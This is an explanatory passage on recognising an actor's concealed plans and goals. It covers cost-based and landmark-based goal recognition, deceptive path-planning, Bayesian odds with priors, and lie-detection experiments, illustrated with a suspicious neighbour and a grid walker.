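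Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2015), in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, studied a simplified setting that could include several actors. With a fixed number of actors, including just one, the time needed to solve the problem grew only as a power of its size. When the number could vary, the problem was NP-complete even if the observer saw only one step. An observer who does not know how many people are involved may therefore face a much harder task than one watching a single neighbour.

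These results concern worst cases, and a householder with four steps and two or three candidate plans can work through the explanations in her head. The results also take the list of plans or goals as given. If an observer's library of plans doesn't include the right one, she could find every explanation the library allows and still miss the correct one.

### Modelling how people carry out plans

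Kautz treated recognition as covering a set of steps with plans from a diagram. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller 2013, first presented in 1999) starts instead from what a person does when carrying out plans. In this model, the actor first chooses one or more plans, which determine his *pending set*, the actions he can now take. He takes one, which removes it from the set and may make others possible, and then chooses again. The observer reasons backwards from the actions she sees to the choices that could have produced them.

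This approach makes several of the difficulties of working from only a few steps easier to handle. If the actor is pursuing two plans, the pending set contains actions from both, and he can switch between them. One action can advance two plans. He can also do something for its own sake, as when the operator of a control system glances at the temperature because he has nothing else to do. A program that fits every step into a larger plan would infer that he meant to change the temperature.

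The model also lets the observer learn from steps that do not occur. Goldman and colleagues describe a space station where an operator may open a panel and start a generator either to get more power or to raise the oxygen level, which also requires starting an oxygen generator. After the first two steps, each goal has a probability of 0.64. The two add up to more than 1 because he may have both goals. If he then checks the temperature, the probability of the oxygen goal falls to 0.48, and if he next adjusts the thermostat, it falls to 0.31. The longer he does other things, the less likely it is that starting the oxygen generator is in his pending set. Similarly, the neighbour said he wanted a key in case a pipe burst. If weeks go by and he never asks where to turn off the water, the householder has some reason to doubt that explanation.

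The observer should not infer anything about the actor's aims from steps that she takes for him. In another example, two plans begin with the same action, and each has a probability of two thirds after the actor takes it. If he then takes the next step of one plan, the probability of the other falls to one third. But if the observer takes that step for him, neither probability changes, although he can now go on to the step after it. Likewise, if the householder gives the neighbour a key before he mentions one, his having it is not evidence that he wanted it, but he can still use it to get in.

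Goldman and colleagues offered the model as a theory and tested their examples with a small program that they did not claim was efficient. They assumed keyhole recognition and still relied on a plan library. In the model, an actor takes every action either for its own sake or as part of a plan he has adopted. The fox invites the rooster to breakfast but has not adopted the plan of eating breakfast with him. To represent this invitation, the library would need a separate entry for luring a rooster out of a tree by pretending to be his host.

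### When the concealed plan is not on the list

The observer's list very likely includes the virtual plan, which the deceiver chose because it is familiar, but it may not include the concealed plan. The householder has thought of burglary, but the neighbour could also be planning to buy goods with stolen card details, have them sent to her address while she is away, and collect them under the pretence of taking in her parcels as a favour. He would need to know her holiday dates, and nobody would question him for picking up her deliveries. If she has never heard of this kind of fraud, she may decide that he is not a burglar and stop worrying.

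None of the methods for producing candidates will correct her mistake. If neighbourliness is the only plan in her library that involves taking in parcels, Kautz's completeness assumption logically implies that the man is being neighbourly. Using probabilities would not help by itself because, as Kautz points out, probabilistic methods also assume that the listed hypotheses are exhaustive. If neighbourliness is the only hypothesis that fits, it receives a probability of 1, however weak the evidence for it. A planner would do no better unless someone had included obtaining goods by fraud in its list of goals.

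The observer can sometimes see signs that her list is missing a plan. She may need more and more separate plans to explain the steps. If the neighbour asks who installed the alarm and later photographs the back door, she can suppose that he is interested in alarms and in photography, but it is odd that these unrelated interests both involve her house. Another sign is that the actor keeps failing to take the next step of any plan she has considered.

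With the planning method, the corresponding sign is that no goal on the list has an optimal plan that includes the observed steps. Ramírez and Geffner's exact test would then leave no goals, which would at least alert the observer. Their approximate methods keep whichever goals account for the most steps, so they return an answer even when every goal fits badly. An observer using them would have to check how well the best goal fits.

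People also produce these signs innocently when they change their minds, make mistakes or take roundabout routes. The more serious problem is that a careful deceiver will not produce them. The fox's compliment and invitation fit a breakfast perfectly, and a rooster who had never heard of foxes eating roosters would have seen no steps that breakfast didn't explain. A familiar plan that fits well is a good candidate, but the observer's list of plans may still be incomplete.

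As a precaution, the observer can keep an entry on the list for an unknown plan. The closest precedent in this literature is a catch-all event called Error, which Kautz suggested for handling simple mistakes. It has a separate version for each action, so any step can be either part of a meaningful plan or an error. Error would be of little use against a deceiver, because the fewest-plans rule would favour neighbourliness, which explains all four of the neighbour's steps with one plan, over four separate errors. An entry for a concealed plan would have to cover several steps together. But if it could cover any steps at all, no other explanation could use fewer plans, so the observer would also need a way to decide how much weight to give it.

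An unknown-plan entry keeps the observer from treating the best plan on her list as the only possible one and prompts her to look for others, but it cannot predict the actor's next step or show her what to protect. Recognition by planning can guide that search because it starts from goals. The householder can list what she has that someone might want, including her silver, her identity and the use of her address, and ask how each of the neighbour's steps would help in getting it. She can do this without knowing in advance how the theft would work, but she has to realise that her address is useful to a thief. A friend who works for a bank or a delivery company may think of that sooner than she does.

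## Weighing the candidate plans against the steps

Once the householder has a list of candidate plans, she has to decide how strongly her neighbour's steps favour one plan over another. If she knows how probable each step would be under each plan, she can combine the steps with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, but she will rarely know this. Goal recognition programs usually estimate these probabilities from effort, and assign a higher probability to a goal the less effort the actor would have wasted in pursuing it.

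### Odds and likelihood ratios

For two competing plans, Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds:

odds after a step = odds before the step × likelihood ratio.

The odds before the step are the first plan's *prior* divided by the second's. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the step under the first plan divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the householder starts with even odds between burglary and neighbourliness, which overstates the chance of burglary for most neighbours but keeps the arithmetic simple. She guesses that 90% of burglars who used this approach would offer to keep a spare key, and that 30% of helpful neighbours would. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the offer raises the odds of burglary to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If burglars and helpful neighbours are equally likely to admire the dog, the compliment has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the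 odds. If the man then gives her a key to his own house, which she thinks a burglar is half as likely to do as a helpful neighbour, the odds of burglary fall to 3 to 2.

A plan can therefore explain a step perfectly and gain nothing from it. Burglary explains the compliment, but so does liking dogs.

The ratios for several steps multiply, as long as each ratio accounts for the earlier steps. A man who has already offered to take in parcels is more likely to offer to keep a key too, whatever his plan, so the second offer may be weaker evidence than it would be alone.

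The householder made up her percentages, and nobody has counted how often burglars and good neighbours offer to keep someone's keys. A recogniser needs another source for such percentages.

### Scoring a goal by wasted effort

Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic recogniser derives the likelihoods from plan costs. For each goal, it compares the lowest-cost plan that includes all the observed steps with the lowest-cost plan that omits at least one of them. The lower the first cost is relative to the second, the more probable the goal.

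Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, simplified this for actors moving through a map. They replaced the second cost with the cost of the best plan overall, whether or not it includes the observed steps, and proved that this changes the result only when every lowest-cost route to a goal includes those steps. They also showed that an observer can rank the goals using only the actor's starting point and current location, because the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal and cancels out of the comparison. In their example, a man crosses an airport terminal several times to buy a paper, use the bathroom and get coffee. Someone who knows only which door he came in by and where he is now will rank the boarding gates in the same order as someone who followed him throughout.

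With equal priors, the score is

*P*(*g*) ∝ exp(−[cost(*n*, *g*) − cost(*s*, *g*)]),

where *g* is a goal, *s* is the start and *n* is where the actor is now. The first cost is what he still has to spend to reach the goal, and the second is what the whole trip would have cost from the start. Their difference falls by one for each unit of real progress towards the goal and rises by one for each unit of retreat. The exponential turns differences into ratios, so a goal whose cost difference is one unit higher than another's gets a weight about 2.7 times smaller. The observer works out a weight for every goal and divides each by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

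Subtracting the length of the shortest route from the start to each goal prevents a nearby goal from winning merely because it is close. Suppose a bakery is 3 steps from a man's house and the station is 20 steps away in the opposite direction. He takes 5 steps towards the station. If he turned back to the bakery, he would walk 13 steps in total, and if he continued to the station, he would walk 20. An observer who looked for the lowest total would choose the bakery, even though that walk would include 10 unnecessary steps and the walk to the station would include none. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) makes the same point with an abstract example, and favours the goal that makes the observed steps less surprising.

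The score relies on actors being roughly efficient. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) counts steps that "align with near optimal plans" as evidence for a goal. The score can still be sensible if an actor wastes some effort, but the observer must decide how heavily to penalise the waste. Ramírez and Geffner's formula multiplies the cost difference by a number, β, which is 1 in the score above. A smaller β makes the probabilities more even without changing the order of the goals. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the exact probabilities, which depend on β and the units used to measure cost.

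On a map, the formula needs only the start and the current location, because a location shows everything relevant about the traveller's progress. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to planning problems in general, replacing the location with a complete description of the situation. For the neighbour, this description would have to include what he has learned and obtained. The householder can't tell how far he has got if she doesn't know whether he has copied her key.

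### Counting landmarks instead

Because finding optimal plans can be slow, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi developed a quicker score based on landmarks, which every plan for a goal must achieve. The simplest version, in *The More the Merrier?!* (2020), is the fraction of a goal's landmarks that the actor has achieved. The version in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) handles goals made up of several subgoals and lets the user set a threshold for keeping goals.

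Suppose a burglar must find out when the house is empty, get a way in, deal with the alarm and carry out the silver. A neighbour who means to look after the house shares the first two steps and then only has to visit it. Once the man has the dates and the key, he has reached 2 of the 4 landmarks for burglary and 2 of the 3 for looking after the house. The innocent goal scores higher only because it has fewer landmarks.

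Both goals share the two landmarks he has achieved, so these are little help in telling which goal he has. A second version of the score corrects for this by giving more weight to landmarks that fewer goals share. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) defines the weight as the inverse of the landmark's frequency among the candidate goals, so a landmark shared by two goals counts half as much as one that belongs to a single goal. This makes the first distinctive step count for more, but it can't help before the actor takes one.

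A landmark score also doesn't count wasted effort. If the neighbour did twenty irrelevant things between asking for the dates and getting the key, his score would be the same. The method has few landmarks to score on an open grid, because a walker can go round almost any square between him and his goal.

### Two goals on a grid

The cost-difference score does work on such a grid. Suppose an actor can move one square up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. A harmful goal is 4 squares right and 6 up from his starting point, and a harmless goal is 4 left and 6 up. Each goal is 10 steps from the start and 8 steps from the other. The observer considers them equally probable at first.

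The actor walks straight up. Each of his first six steps brings him one step closer to both goals, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. He is then 4 steps from either goal, so both cost differences are 4 − 10 = −6 and the odds are still even.

His seventh step is to the right. The harmful goal is now 3 steps away and the harmless one 5, so their cost differences are −7 and −5. The odds in favour of the harmful goal are

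exp(7) / exp(5) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4,

which makes its probability 7.4 / 8.4, or 0.88.

| Steps taken | Distance to harmful goal | Distance to harmless goal | Probability of harmful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 0.998 |

Although the seventh step looks no more suspicious than the others, it changes the odds because an actor heading for the harmless goal would have to undo it, making his trip 12 steps long instead of 10. With a β of 0.1, the same step would raise the probability only to 0.55.

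The actor could have turned right at once. From the square to the right of the start, the harmful goal is 9 steps away and the harmless one 11, so the harmful goal's probability would have been 0.88 after a single step. Both routes to the harmful goal are 10 steps long, so an actor can cover more than half the distance before taking the first informative step, without lengthening his walk.

### The radius of maximum probability

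Once he gets within a certain distance of the harmful goal, that goal must rank first. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) calls this distance the *radius of maximum probability* and shows how to calculate it without working out any probabilities.

Let *a* be the distance from the start to the harmful goal, *b* the distance from the start to the harmless goal, and *c* the distance between the goals. Somewhere on a shortest route between the two goals, their scores are equal. If that point is at distance *r* from the harmful goal, it is at distance *c* − *r* from the harmless one. Setting the two cost differences equal gives

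*r* − *a* = (*c* − *r*) − *b*,

and therefore

*r* = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2.

An actor closer than *r* to the harmful goal must be further than *c* − *r* from the harmless one, because the shortest route between the two goals is *c*. The harmful goal then has the lower cost difference and ranks first, whatever route the actor took to get there. If there are several other goals, the observer calculates *r* for each of them and uses the smallest.

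On the grid, the radius is (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4. The actor can make at most 10 − 4 = 6 steps of progress toward the harmful goal before it ranks first permanently. He can still take as long as he likes by wandering outside the radius. The radius guarantees nothing about places outside it, and the early turn to the right showed that the harmful goal can already rank first from 9 steps away.

The radius depends on how the goals are arranged. If the harmless goal is on the way to the harmful one, the actor's first step past it gives him away. If the harmful goal is on the way to the harmless one, the radius can shrink to zero. Suppose the harmful goal is 4 steps from the start, and the harmless one is 8 steps further along the same road. The formula gives (8 + 4 − 12) / 2 = 0, and the odds are still even when the actor reaches the harmful goal. The householder would face this problem if the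 neighbour only wanted her key for an hour to copy it. A helpful man would also take every step up to getting the key, so none of those steps would favour theft.

Masters and Sardina relate the radius to *worst case distinctiveness*, a measure by Keren, Gal and Karpas of how many steps an efficient actor can take before an observer can identify his goal. It is 6 on the grid. Keren and colleagues introduced it to redesign settings so that goals become clear sooner. The householder could do something similar by leaving the spare key with a friend and telling the neighbour to ring her if a pipe bursts. A helpful neighbour would then have less reason to ask for his own key, so the request would be stronger evidence if he still made it.

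Long stretches of uninformative steps also occur when nobody is trying to mislead. Masters and Sardina generated shortest paths, with no attempt at deception, for 50 problems on video game maps, and added three other possible destinations to each problem. A tenth of the way to the radius, the true goal was not yet ranked first on 78% of the paths. Halfway there, the figure was 40%, and just before the radius it was 12%. An observer who has seen only ambiguous steps has therefore learned little about whether the actor is hiding something.

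### Actors who waste effort

So far the grid actor has walked efficiently. Suppose instead that after his first six steps he walks in a 10-step circle back to the same square, and only then steps to the right. The score based on his start and current location is still 0.88, because the circle doesn't affect it. Ramírez and Geffner's original formula does worse, because the pointless detour raises the probability it gives the harmful goal from 0.81 to 0.88.

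*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proves that this flaw is general. Whenever an actor's steps become more wasteful by the same amount for every goal, that formula raises the probability of whichever goal was already most probable. In another of the paper's tests, an actor zigzagged between three goals, and the formula gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and, a few steps later, gave a different goal more than 0.99. Masters and Sardina found a different fault in a formula by Vered and colleagues, which divides the cost of an optimal plan for a goal by the cost of an optimal plan that includes the observed steps. As the waste grows, this formula comes to favour the most distant goal, wherever the actor is.

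An observer who doesn't know the real goal can't call a step wasteful just because it doesn't serve one of the candidate goals. Masters and Sardina describe a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is a poor start on soup but an efficient start on boiled potatoes. Heating the oven serves none of the three dishes, and getting out a frying pan, peeling potatoes and then opening a can of soup is inefficient for all of them. Only these last two cases show that something is wrong with the observer's assumptions.

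Masters and Sardina turned this idea into a measure of how rational the actor appears. They calculate the ratio from Vered and colleagues' formula for each goal and keep the highest. This value equals 1 if the steps are efficient for at least one goal, and falls towards 0 as the steps become wasteful for every goal. Their recogniser raises the value to a chosen power and uses the result as β in the exponential score. The goals stay in the same order as before, but their probabilities move closer together as the actor's behaviour becomes more erratic.

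When the grid actor circles before his step to the right, his shortest trip to the harmful goal becomes 20 steps instead of 10, and his shortest trip to the harmless goal becomes 22. The higher of the two ratios is 10/20, or 0.5. With a power of 2, the setting Masters and Sardina used in their examples, β is 0.25, and the probability of the harmful goal is 0.62.

| Formula | Direct walk, seventh step to the right | Circle of 10 steps first |
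|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner, β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Start and current location only | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Self-adjusting β | 0.88 | 0.62 |

In Masters and Sardina's test with three goals, the leading goal had a probability of 0.98 when the actor first reached a certain square. Its probability fell to 0.58 after the actor looped back to that square once, and to 0.34 after ten loops, barely above the one-third it would have if all three goals were equally likely.

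The method is slow to regain confidence. If the grid actor finishes his circle and walks straight towards the harmful goal, the method gives that goal a probability of only 0.82 when he is one step away, compared with 0.998 if he had never circled. A deceiver could wander early on to keep the observer in doubt later. Masters and Sardina left the problem of restoring confidence after erratic behaviour to future work.

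They also suggested that a system could treat low confidence as a warning of possible deception, or as a reason to have a person watch the actor. This is a reasonable use of the measure, but it can't establish why the actor was inefficient. Masters and Sardina list deliberate deception as one possible cause, along with actual irrationality, such as drunkenness, and costs the observer did not expect. The actor may also be heading for a goal that is missing from the observer's list. A man walking to a third place on the grid could seem to be taking a wasteful route to either of the two listed places while taking the shortest route to his own.

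Costs that the observer doesn't expect are probably common. In the tests in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), an actor follows the best route on a private map of costs that the observer can't see, so it may appear to be taking a poor one. The same is true of a neighbour who crosses the street to avoid a dog he fears.

Habits have a similar effect. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who could reach the grocery equally fast by two routes but always takes the one through a park to the north. One day she leaves home and walks east, an efficient way to start towards either the grocery or her workplace. A recogniser that assumes only that she moves efficiently rates the two goals about equally likely, but someone who knows her habits would infer that she is going to work. Elhadad and colleagues trained a program to imitate recorded examples of actors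 pursuing each goal, then checked which imitation best matched a new set of steps. When actors had such fixed preferences, the program recognised their goals almost perfectly, while an earlier method that assumed efficient behaviour did little better than chance.

That approach needs examples of people pursuing every goal on the list, including the harmful one. A supermarket could record thousands of shopping trips, but the householder has no recordings of burglars making friends with their victims. Masters and colleagues note that few labelled datasets cover the early stages of suspicious behaviour, which often come before any crime.

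Wasted effort is evidence of deceit only if deceivers waste effort more often than other people do. They may, since Masters and Sardina cite a study by Jian and colleagues in which people who drew paths meant to deceive typically made them spiral or zigzag. But if 40% of deceivers and 20% of honest people took detours, a detour would only double the odds of deceit. An actor can also deceive without a detour, as the grid actor did by walking straight up for six steps. Masters and colleagues conclude that goal recognition can flag irrational behaviour but cannot resolve it, though people tend to find aimless movement near a dangerous goal suspicious. When behaviour is so erratic that the self-adjusting recogniser scores all goals alike, the steps have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the observer's odds do not change.

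## Judging whether a plan is plausible in its context

A plan can fit every observed step and still be a poor explanation, because fit depends only on how probable the steps would be if the actor had that plan. The observer also needs to know how probable it was, before any steps were seen, that the actor would have it. The examples so far started with even odds, so this question did not arise.

### The case for priors

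Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, separated constructing plans that could explain some actions from choosing the best one, and used probability theory for the choice. In one of their examples, a man called Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He may be taking a trip, or he may be going to bomb an aeroplane. Most people would assume that he is taking a trip, because far more people take trips than bomb aeroplanes. Charniak and Goldman handled this by giving each plan a prior probability. Pynadath and Wellman (2013), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, first presented in 1995, use the example to show a problem with rules that consider only the form of an explanation. Each explanation contains one plan, so Kautz's rule of assuming the fewest plans may not be able to choose between them, and a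 rule that prefers more general plans may not be able to either.

Priors also explain why the fewest-plans rule often works. As Goldman and colleagues note, if all plans are about equally likely, an explanation with one plan is more probable than an explanation with two. The rule fails when the single plan is rare enough. In the example of the man who gets a gun and goes to a bank, suppose that on a given day 1 man in 100 goes hunting, 1 in 50 cashes a cheque and 1 in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, 1 man in 5,000 does both, which is 200 men for every robber. Even if only a tenth of those men got the gun before going to the bank, there would still be 20 of them for every robber.

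These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Charniak and Goldman wrote in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (2013, first presented in 1989) that they would like to collect statistics for the probabilities they needed but had no idea how. Rough priors can still be enough to decide between two plans when one is much more common than the other. An observer who overestimates the number of bombers a hundredfold will still conclude that Jack is almost certainly taking a trip.

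### From context to plan

A prior for travellers in general leaves out what the observer knows about Jack. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, gives an example where such knowledge matters because only the context can show which plan a question belongs to. A man asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If he has just looked at his bare wrist, he wants to know the time. If he has been arguing with a friend about what kind of watches robots have, he wants to know the make. If he and the robot are trapped in a burning room and he has just picked up duct tape and a pencil, he wants parts for a device that will get them out.

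In Pynadath and Wellman's model, a rational actor constructs a plan from his beliefs about the world, his preferences and his capabilities, meaning the actions he thinks he can take. The context shapes all three, which together determine his plan. The plan determines his actions, which change the world.

Suppose the observer learns that Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation. Jack may then know more than most travellers about explosives and airport security, want publicity for his group, and be able to hide a bomb. Each of these makes a bombing more probable, even before he packs anything. An important diplomat's booking makes a flight a more attractive target only if Jack knows about it. If he wrongly believes a diplomat is on board, that affects his plan in the same way.

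Pynadath and Wellman assume that once the plan is fixed, the context has no further influence on the actor's actions. If the observer describes each plan fully enough for this to hold, she can calculate

odds after the steps = odds in this context × likelihood ratio of the steps.

She must not count the same fact twice. If she has already raised the odds of a bombing because Jack belongs to the organisation, she can't raise them again because of his membership when he reaches the airport. If she knows nothing about the context, the first term is the ratio of the general priors.

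Pynadath and Wellman built the model as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences, with probabilities attached. They applied it to highway driving. The observer is driving in the middle lane of a three-lane highway when the car behind her moves into the right lane. Its driver may be about to pass her, or he may just want to be in the slower lane. Drivers in the model prefer to pass on the left, so at first the observer should consider a pass less likely. She then takes the surrounding traffic into account.

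| What the observer knows | Probability of passing | Probability of moving one lane right |
|---|---|---|
| The car behind has moved right | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Another car was blocking the left lane | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| No other cars were nearby | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Each row adds to what she knew before. The car in the left lane roughly doubles the odds of a pass, although the driver behind has done nothing new. With the left lane blocked, anyone who wants to pass has to do it on the right.

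Pynadath and Wellman derived these figures from assumptions they built into the network, and they report no comparison with real traffic. They also assume that the driver sees the surrounding cars correctly. If he had not noticed the car on his left, it could not have influenced his plan.

### Questions to ask of a plan

An observer without a network can still ask about each part of this model. She should do so for both the innocent plan and the harmful one, because a doubt that applies equally to both doesn't change their relative odds.

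A plan is more plausible if the actor has reason to want its goal. Nearly everyone could use the money from a householder's silver, so the fact that the neighbour could use it is only weak evidence that he plans to steal it. The evidence would be stronger if he had recently lost his job and owed money to someone dangerous. The friendly plan needs a motive too. A man who expects to live next door for years has more reason to exchange favours with the family than one who has rented the house for three weeks.

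A plan is more plausible if the actor believes, rightly or wrongly, that he has the knowledge and means to carry it out. To burgle the house during the holiday, the neighbour needs the dates and a way in, and he has asked about both. If he also needs an alarm code that he can't get, burglary becomes less plausible, unless he thinks the alarm is a dummy. The observer may underestimate what he can do, for example by not knowing that he used to install alarms.

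A plan is less plausible if the actor knows of a simpler way to the same end and could use it. If the neighbour could break a back window unnoticed, he would not need to spend weeks making friends before a burglary. If the family fears a burst pipe, they could turn off the water before they leave, and nobody would need a key. But the neighbour may never have thought of turning off the water, and the burglar may be afraid of the dog. The fox has no simple alternative, because he can't reach the rooster in the tree. An observer who uses a cost-based score should not lower the odds again for wasted effort, because the score already penalises it.

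An observer can test a suspected plan by looking for what else should be visible if it were real. In the space station example of Goldman and colleagues, the operator's failure to start the oxygen generator counted against the oxygen goal and raised the probability that he wanted more power from 0.64 to 0.83. The householder can similarly check how the neighbour has treated other people. Suppose she thinks 80% of truly helpful neighbours would have offered a favour to someone else in the street by now, but only 20% of burglars would. If she asks around and nobody has had an offer, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1 in favour of burglary. Not having heard of any offers would be much weaker evidence if she had not asked.

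### The grid with a rare harmful goal

With equal priors, the harmful goal on the grid became the most likely at the seventh of ten steps, when the actor first turned right. If only 1 in 100 people who start from that square are heading for the harmful goal, the prior odds are 99 to 1 against it, but the actor's route and the observer's score stay the same.

| Steps taken | Probability of harmful goal, equal priors | Probability of harmful goal, prior of 1 in 100 |
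|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | 88% | 7% |
| 8 | 98% | 36% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 97% |

The harmful goal now becomes the more likely goal only at the ninth step, with one step left. Each step to the right still multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but it takes three such steps to overcome odds of 99 to 1.

The radius of maximum probability shrinks for the same reason. When the odds against the harmful goal are 99 to 1, the formula becomes

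*r* = (*c* + *a* − *b* − ln 99) / 2,

which reduces the radius from 4 steps to about 1.7. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the harmful goal would have a probability of only 23% when the actor was standing on it. The score measures his progress towards each goal and does not take account of what he does when he arrives, so the observer would have to watch for that separately.

A low prior delays recognition this much only because the actor put off his informative steps. If he had started by walking three squares to the right, the probability of the harmful goal would have reached 80% with seven steps to go. Knowledge of the context can also bring recognition forward. If, for example, the observer learned that the actor had threatened someone there, and this made the odds of the harmful goal ten times higher, its probability would be 43% after the seventh step and 85% after the eighth. On this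 grid, learning that fact would raise the odds slightly more than seeing one step to the right.

### How people use context and plausibility

People rely on context when they have little other evidence. In *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) told 80 people about trivia game players who had a chance to cheat and all denied cheating. The players were fictional, so the researchers could set how useful each cue would be for judging honesty. Participants learned about four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice or more pauses, by judging 40 players who showed each one and finding out after each judgment whether they were right. Depending on the cue, between 20% and 80% of the players who showed it were telling the truth.

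The researchers then told some participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat. They told the others that it was so hard that most players must have cheated to do as well as they claimed. When a cue was uninformative because half the players who showed it were honest, participants accepted 67% of denials if they thought the game was easy and 41% if they thought it was hard. The context made less difference when the cue was more informative.

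Bayes' rule would produce a similar pattern. In a model that Street and colleagues fitted to the results, the context carried about as much weight as a cue that is right 60% of the time. Changing the context from hard to easy would raise the probability of honesty from 40% to 60% if the cue were worthless, but only from 73% to 86% if the cue indicated honesty and was right 80% of the time. However, a model in which people used only the more informative of the cue and the context fitted individual participants about equally well, so it is unclear whether people combined the two. The experiment also can't show whether context made people more accurate, because there were no real players to judge.

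Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, studied plausibility with a game in which people took turns lying and detecting lies. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The receiver can't see the draw and must either accept the report or call it a lie. In one version, if the receiver accepts the report, the sender earns a point for each red marble reported and the receiver earns a point for each blue one. If the receiver catches a lie, the sender loses five points and the receiver gains five. A receiver who makes a false accusation loses five. The sender therefore gains by exaggerating only if the receiver accepts the exaggerated report.

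In the first experiment, 212 people played with boxes that were 20%, 50% or 80% red. Senders who earned points for red adjusted their lies to the box. Allowing for what they had drawn, their false reports averaged 4.8, 5.5 and 6.3 red marbles respectively. Receivers considered the box too. When senders earned points for red, the report receivers were most willing to accept rose from 2.5 red marbles with the 20% box to 4.6 with the 80% box. When senders earned points for blue, it rose from 5.4 to 7.1. So receivers were less willing to believe a report that favoured the sender, even when the box was the same.

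An improbable report is not necessarily suspicious. In *Designing good deception*, an earlier study with a similar game, Oey, Schachner and Vul compared players with a model of a receiver who ignores the sender's motive. If half the marbles in the box are red, such a receiver challenges a report of one red marble as readily as a report of nine because both are equally unlikely, even though a sender who earns points for red has no reason to invent a low number. The 193 people in the first experiment challenged higher reports more often, although they saw few very low ones.

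In the second experiment of 2022, with 258 people, the sender saw a whole box of marbles, while the receiver saw only the marbles behind a window. Senders lied more often and told bigger lies when the window showed more red. The proportion of red behind the window accounted for about 12% of the variation in their lies, and the true proportion in the whole box for only 0.3%. Senders chose lies that would seem plausible to someone with the receiver's limited view.

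The stakes in these games were low, and the opponent was a computer, although participants in at least the first 2022 experiment believed it was a person. Switching roles every round may have encouraged participants to think more about the other side. A number is also much simpler than a plan, and nobody had to keep up a false story over several steps.

### When the deceiver chooses a plausible plan

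The main objection to judging plans by their plausibility is that a competent deceiver chooses a plausible virtual plan. The fox offers breakfast because guests do go to breakfast, and the neighbour offers favours because neighbours do exchange them. If the deceiver imitates something that honest people often do, the observer's priors make the pretence more believable. He can also test a pretence in advance against the questions an observer would ask, and drop it if it fails.

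He can also influence the answers by choosing what to tell her. Charniak and Goldman argue that people jump to conclusions about plans more readily in stories than in life because they expect a storyteller to mention only what is relevant. If a story mentions that Jack took Mary to a restaurant and that the menu was in French, readers wonder whether this will be a problem, although most people who go to such restaurants can read the menu. If a writer is *k* times more likely to mention an object when it has a role in a plan, mentioning the object makes such a role *k* times more probable. An actor's explanations can similarly make a suspicious plan look reasonable, because he also selects which facts to mention.

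To meet this objection, the observer must check plausibility against facts the actor does not control. The driver in Pynadath and Wellman's example can signal a turn he doesn't intend to make, but he doesn't control whether there is another car in the left lane. Their network allows for drivers who forget to signal or signal wrongly, but it does not treat the signal as part of a plan to mislead. An observer who suspected such a plan would have to give the signal less weight, but could give the car in the left lane the same weight as before. Similarly, the fox can't change what foxes eat by anything it says. In the marble game, the view through the window would no longer mislead a receiver who could see the whole box.

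The householder could call the letting agent, on a number she has found herself, and ask how long the neighbour's lease is. She could ask a plumber whether someone with a key could do much about a burst pipe. If the answers fit the friendly plan, they support it better than the neighbour's assurances would, because he had no part in producing the answers.

A fact outside the actor's control helps distinguish between two plans only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose the neighbour asks for the key during a hard frost, when pipes often burst. The householder can confirm the frost, and he did not cause it, but a burglar could have waited for one to use as an excuse. The frost therefore makes the request more understandable without showing which plan he has. She would learn more by asking the letting agent whether he has taken the house for years, provided that a burglar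 would be less likely than an honest tenant to have done so.

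## Allowing for an actor who shapes what the observer sees

The neighbour can't control what the letting agent and the plumber tell the householder, but he does choose his own steps. If he knows that she is watching, he can choose them for how they will look, hiding some and adding others only to reassure her. This is adversarial recognition, and in this case a likelihood worked out for an actor who isn't thinking about the observer may be badly wrong.

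The householder counted it in her neighbour's favour when he gave her a key to his house, because she thought a burglar was half as likely to do this as a helpful neighbour. But a burglar who expects her to reason this way has a motive to give her a key. If such burglars do this as often as helpful neighbours, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from being given the key.

The same mistake can make her overlook evidence. On the grid, the actor's first six steps straight up left the odds even because they brought him equally close to both goals. Each goal has 210 shortest routes, and only one of them begins with six steps up. Suppose that actors with the harmless goal pick a shortest route at random. Half of those with the harmful goal do the same, and the other half know about the observer and put off turning for as long as possible. Six steps straight up are then more than 100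 times as probable if the goal is harmful. But if a quarter of ordinary walkers go straight up first because they like to turn only once, the six steps are only 2.5 times as probable, so the observer needs to know how honest people walk as well as how deceivers do.

### Inferring hidden steps from their effects

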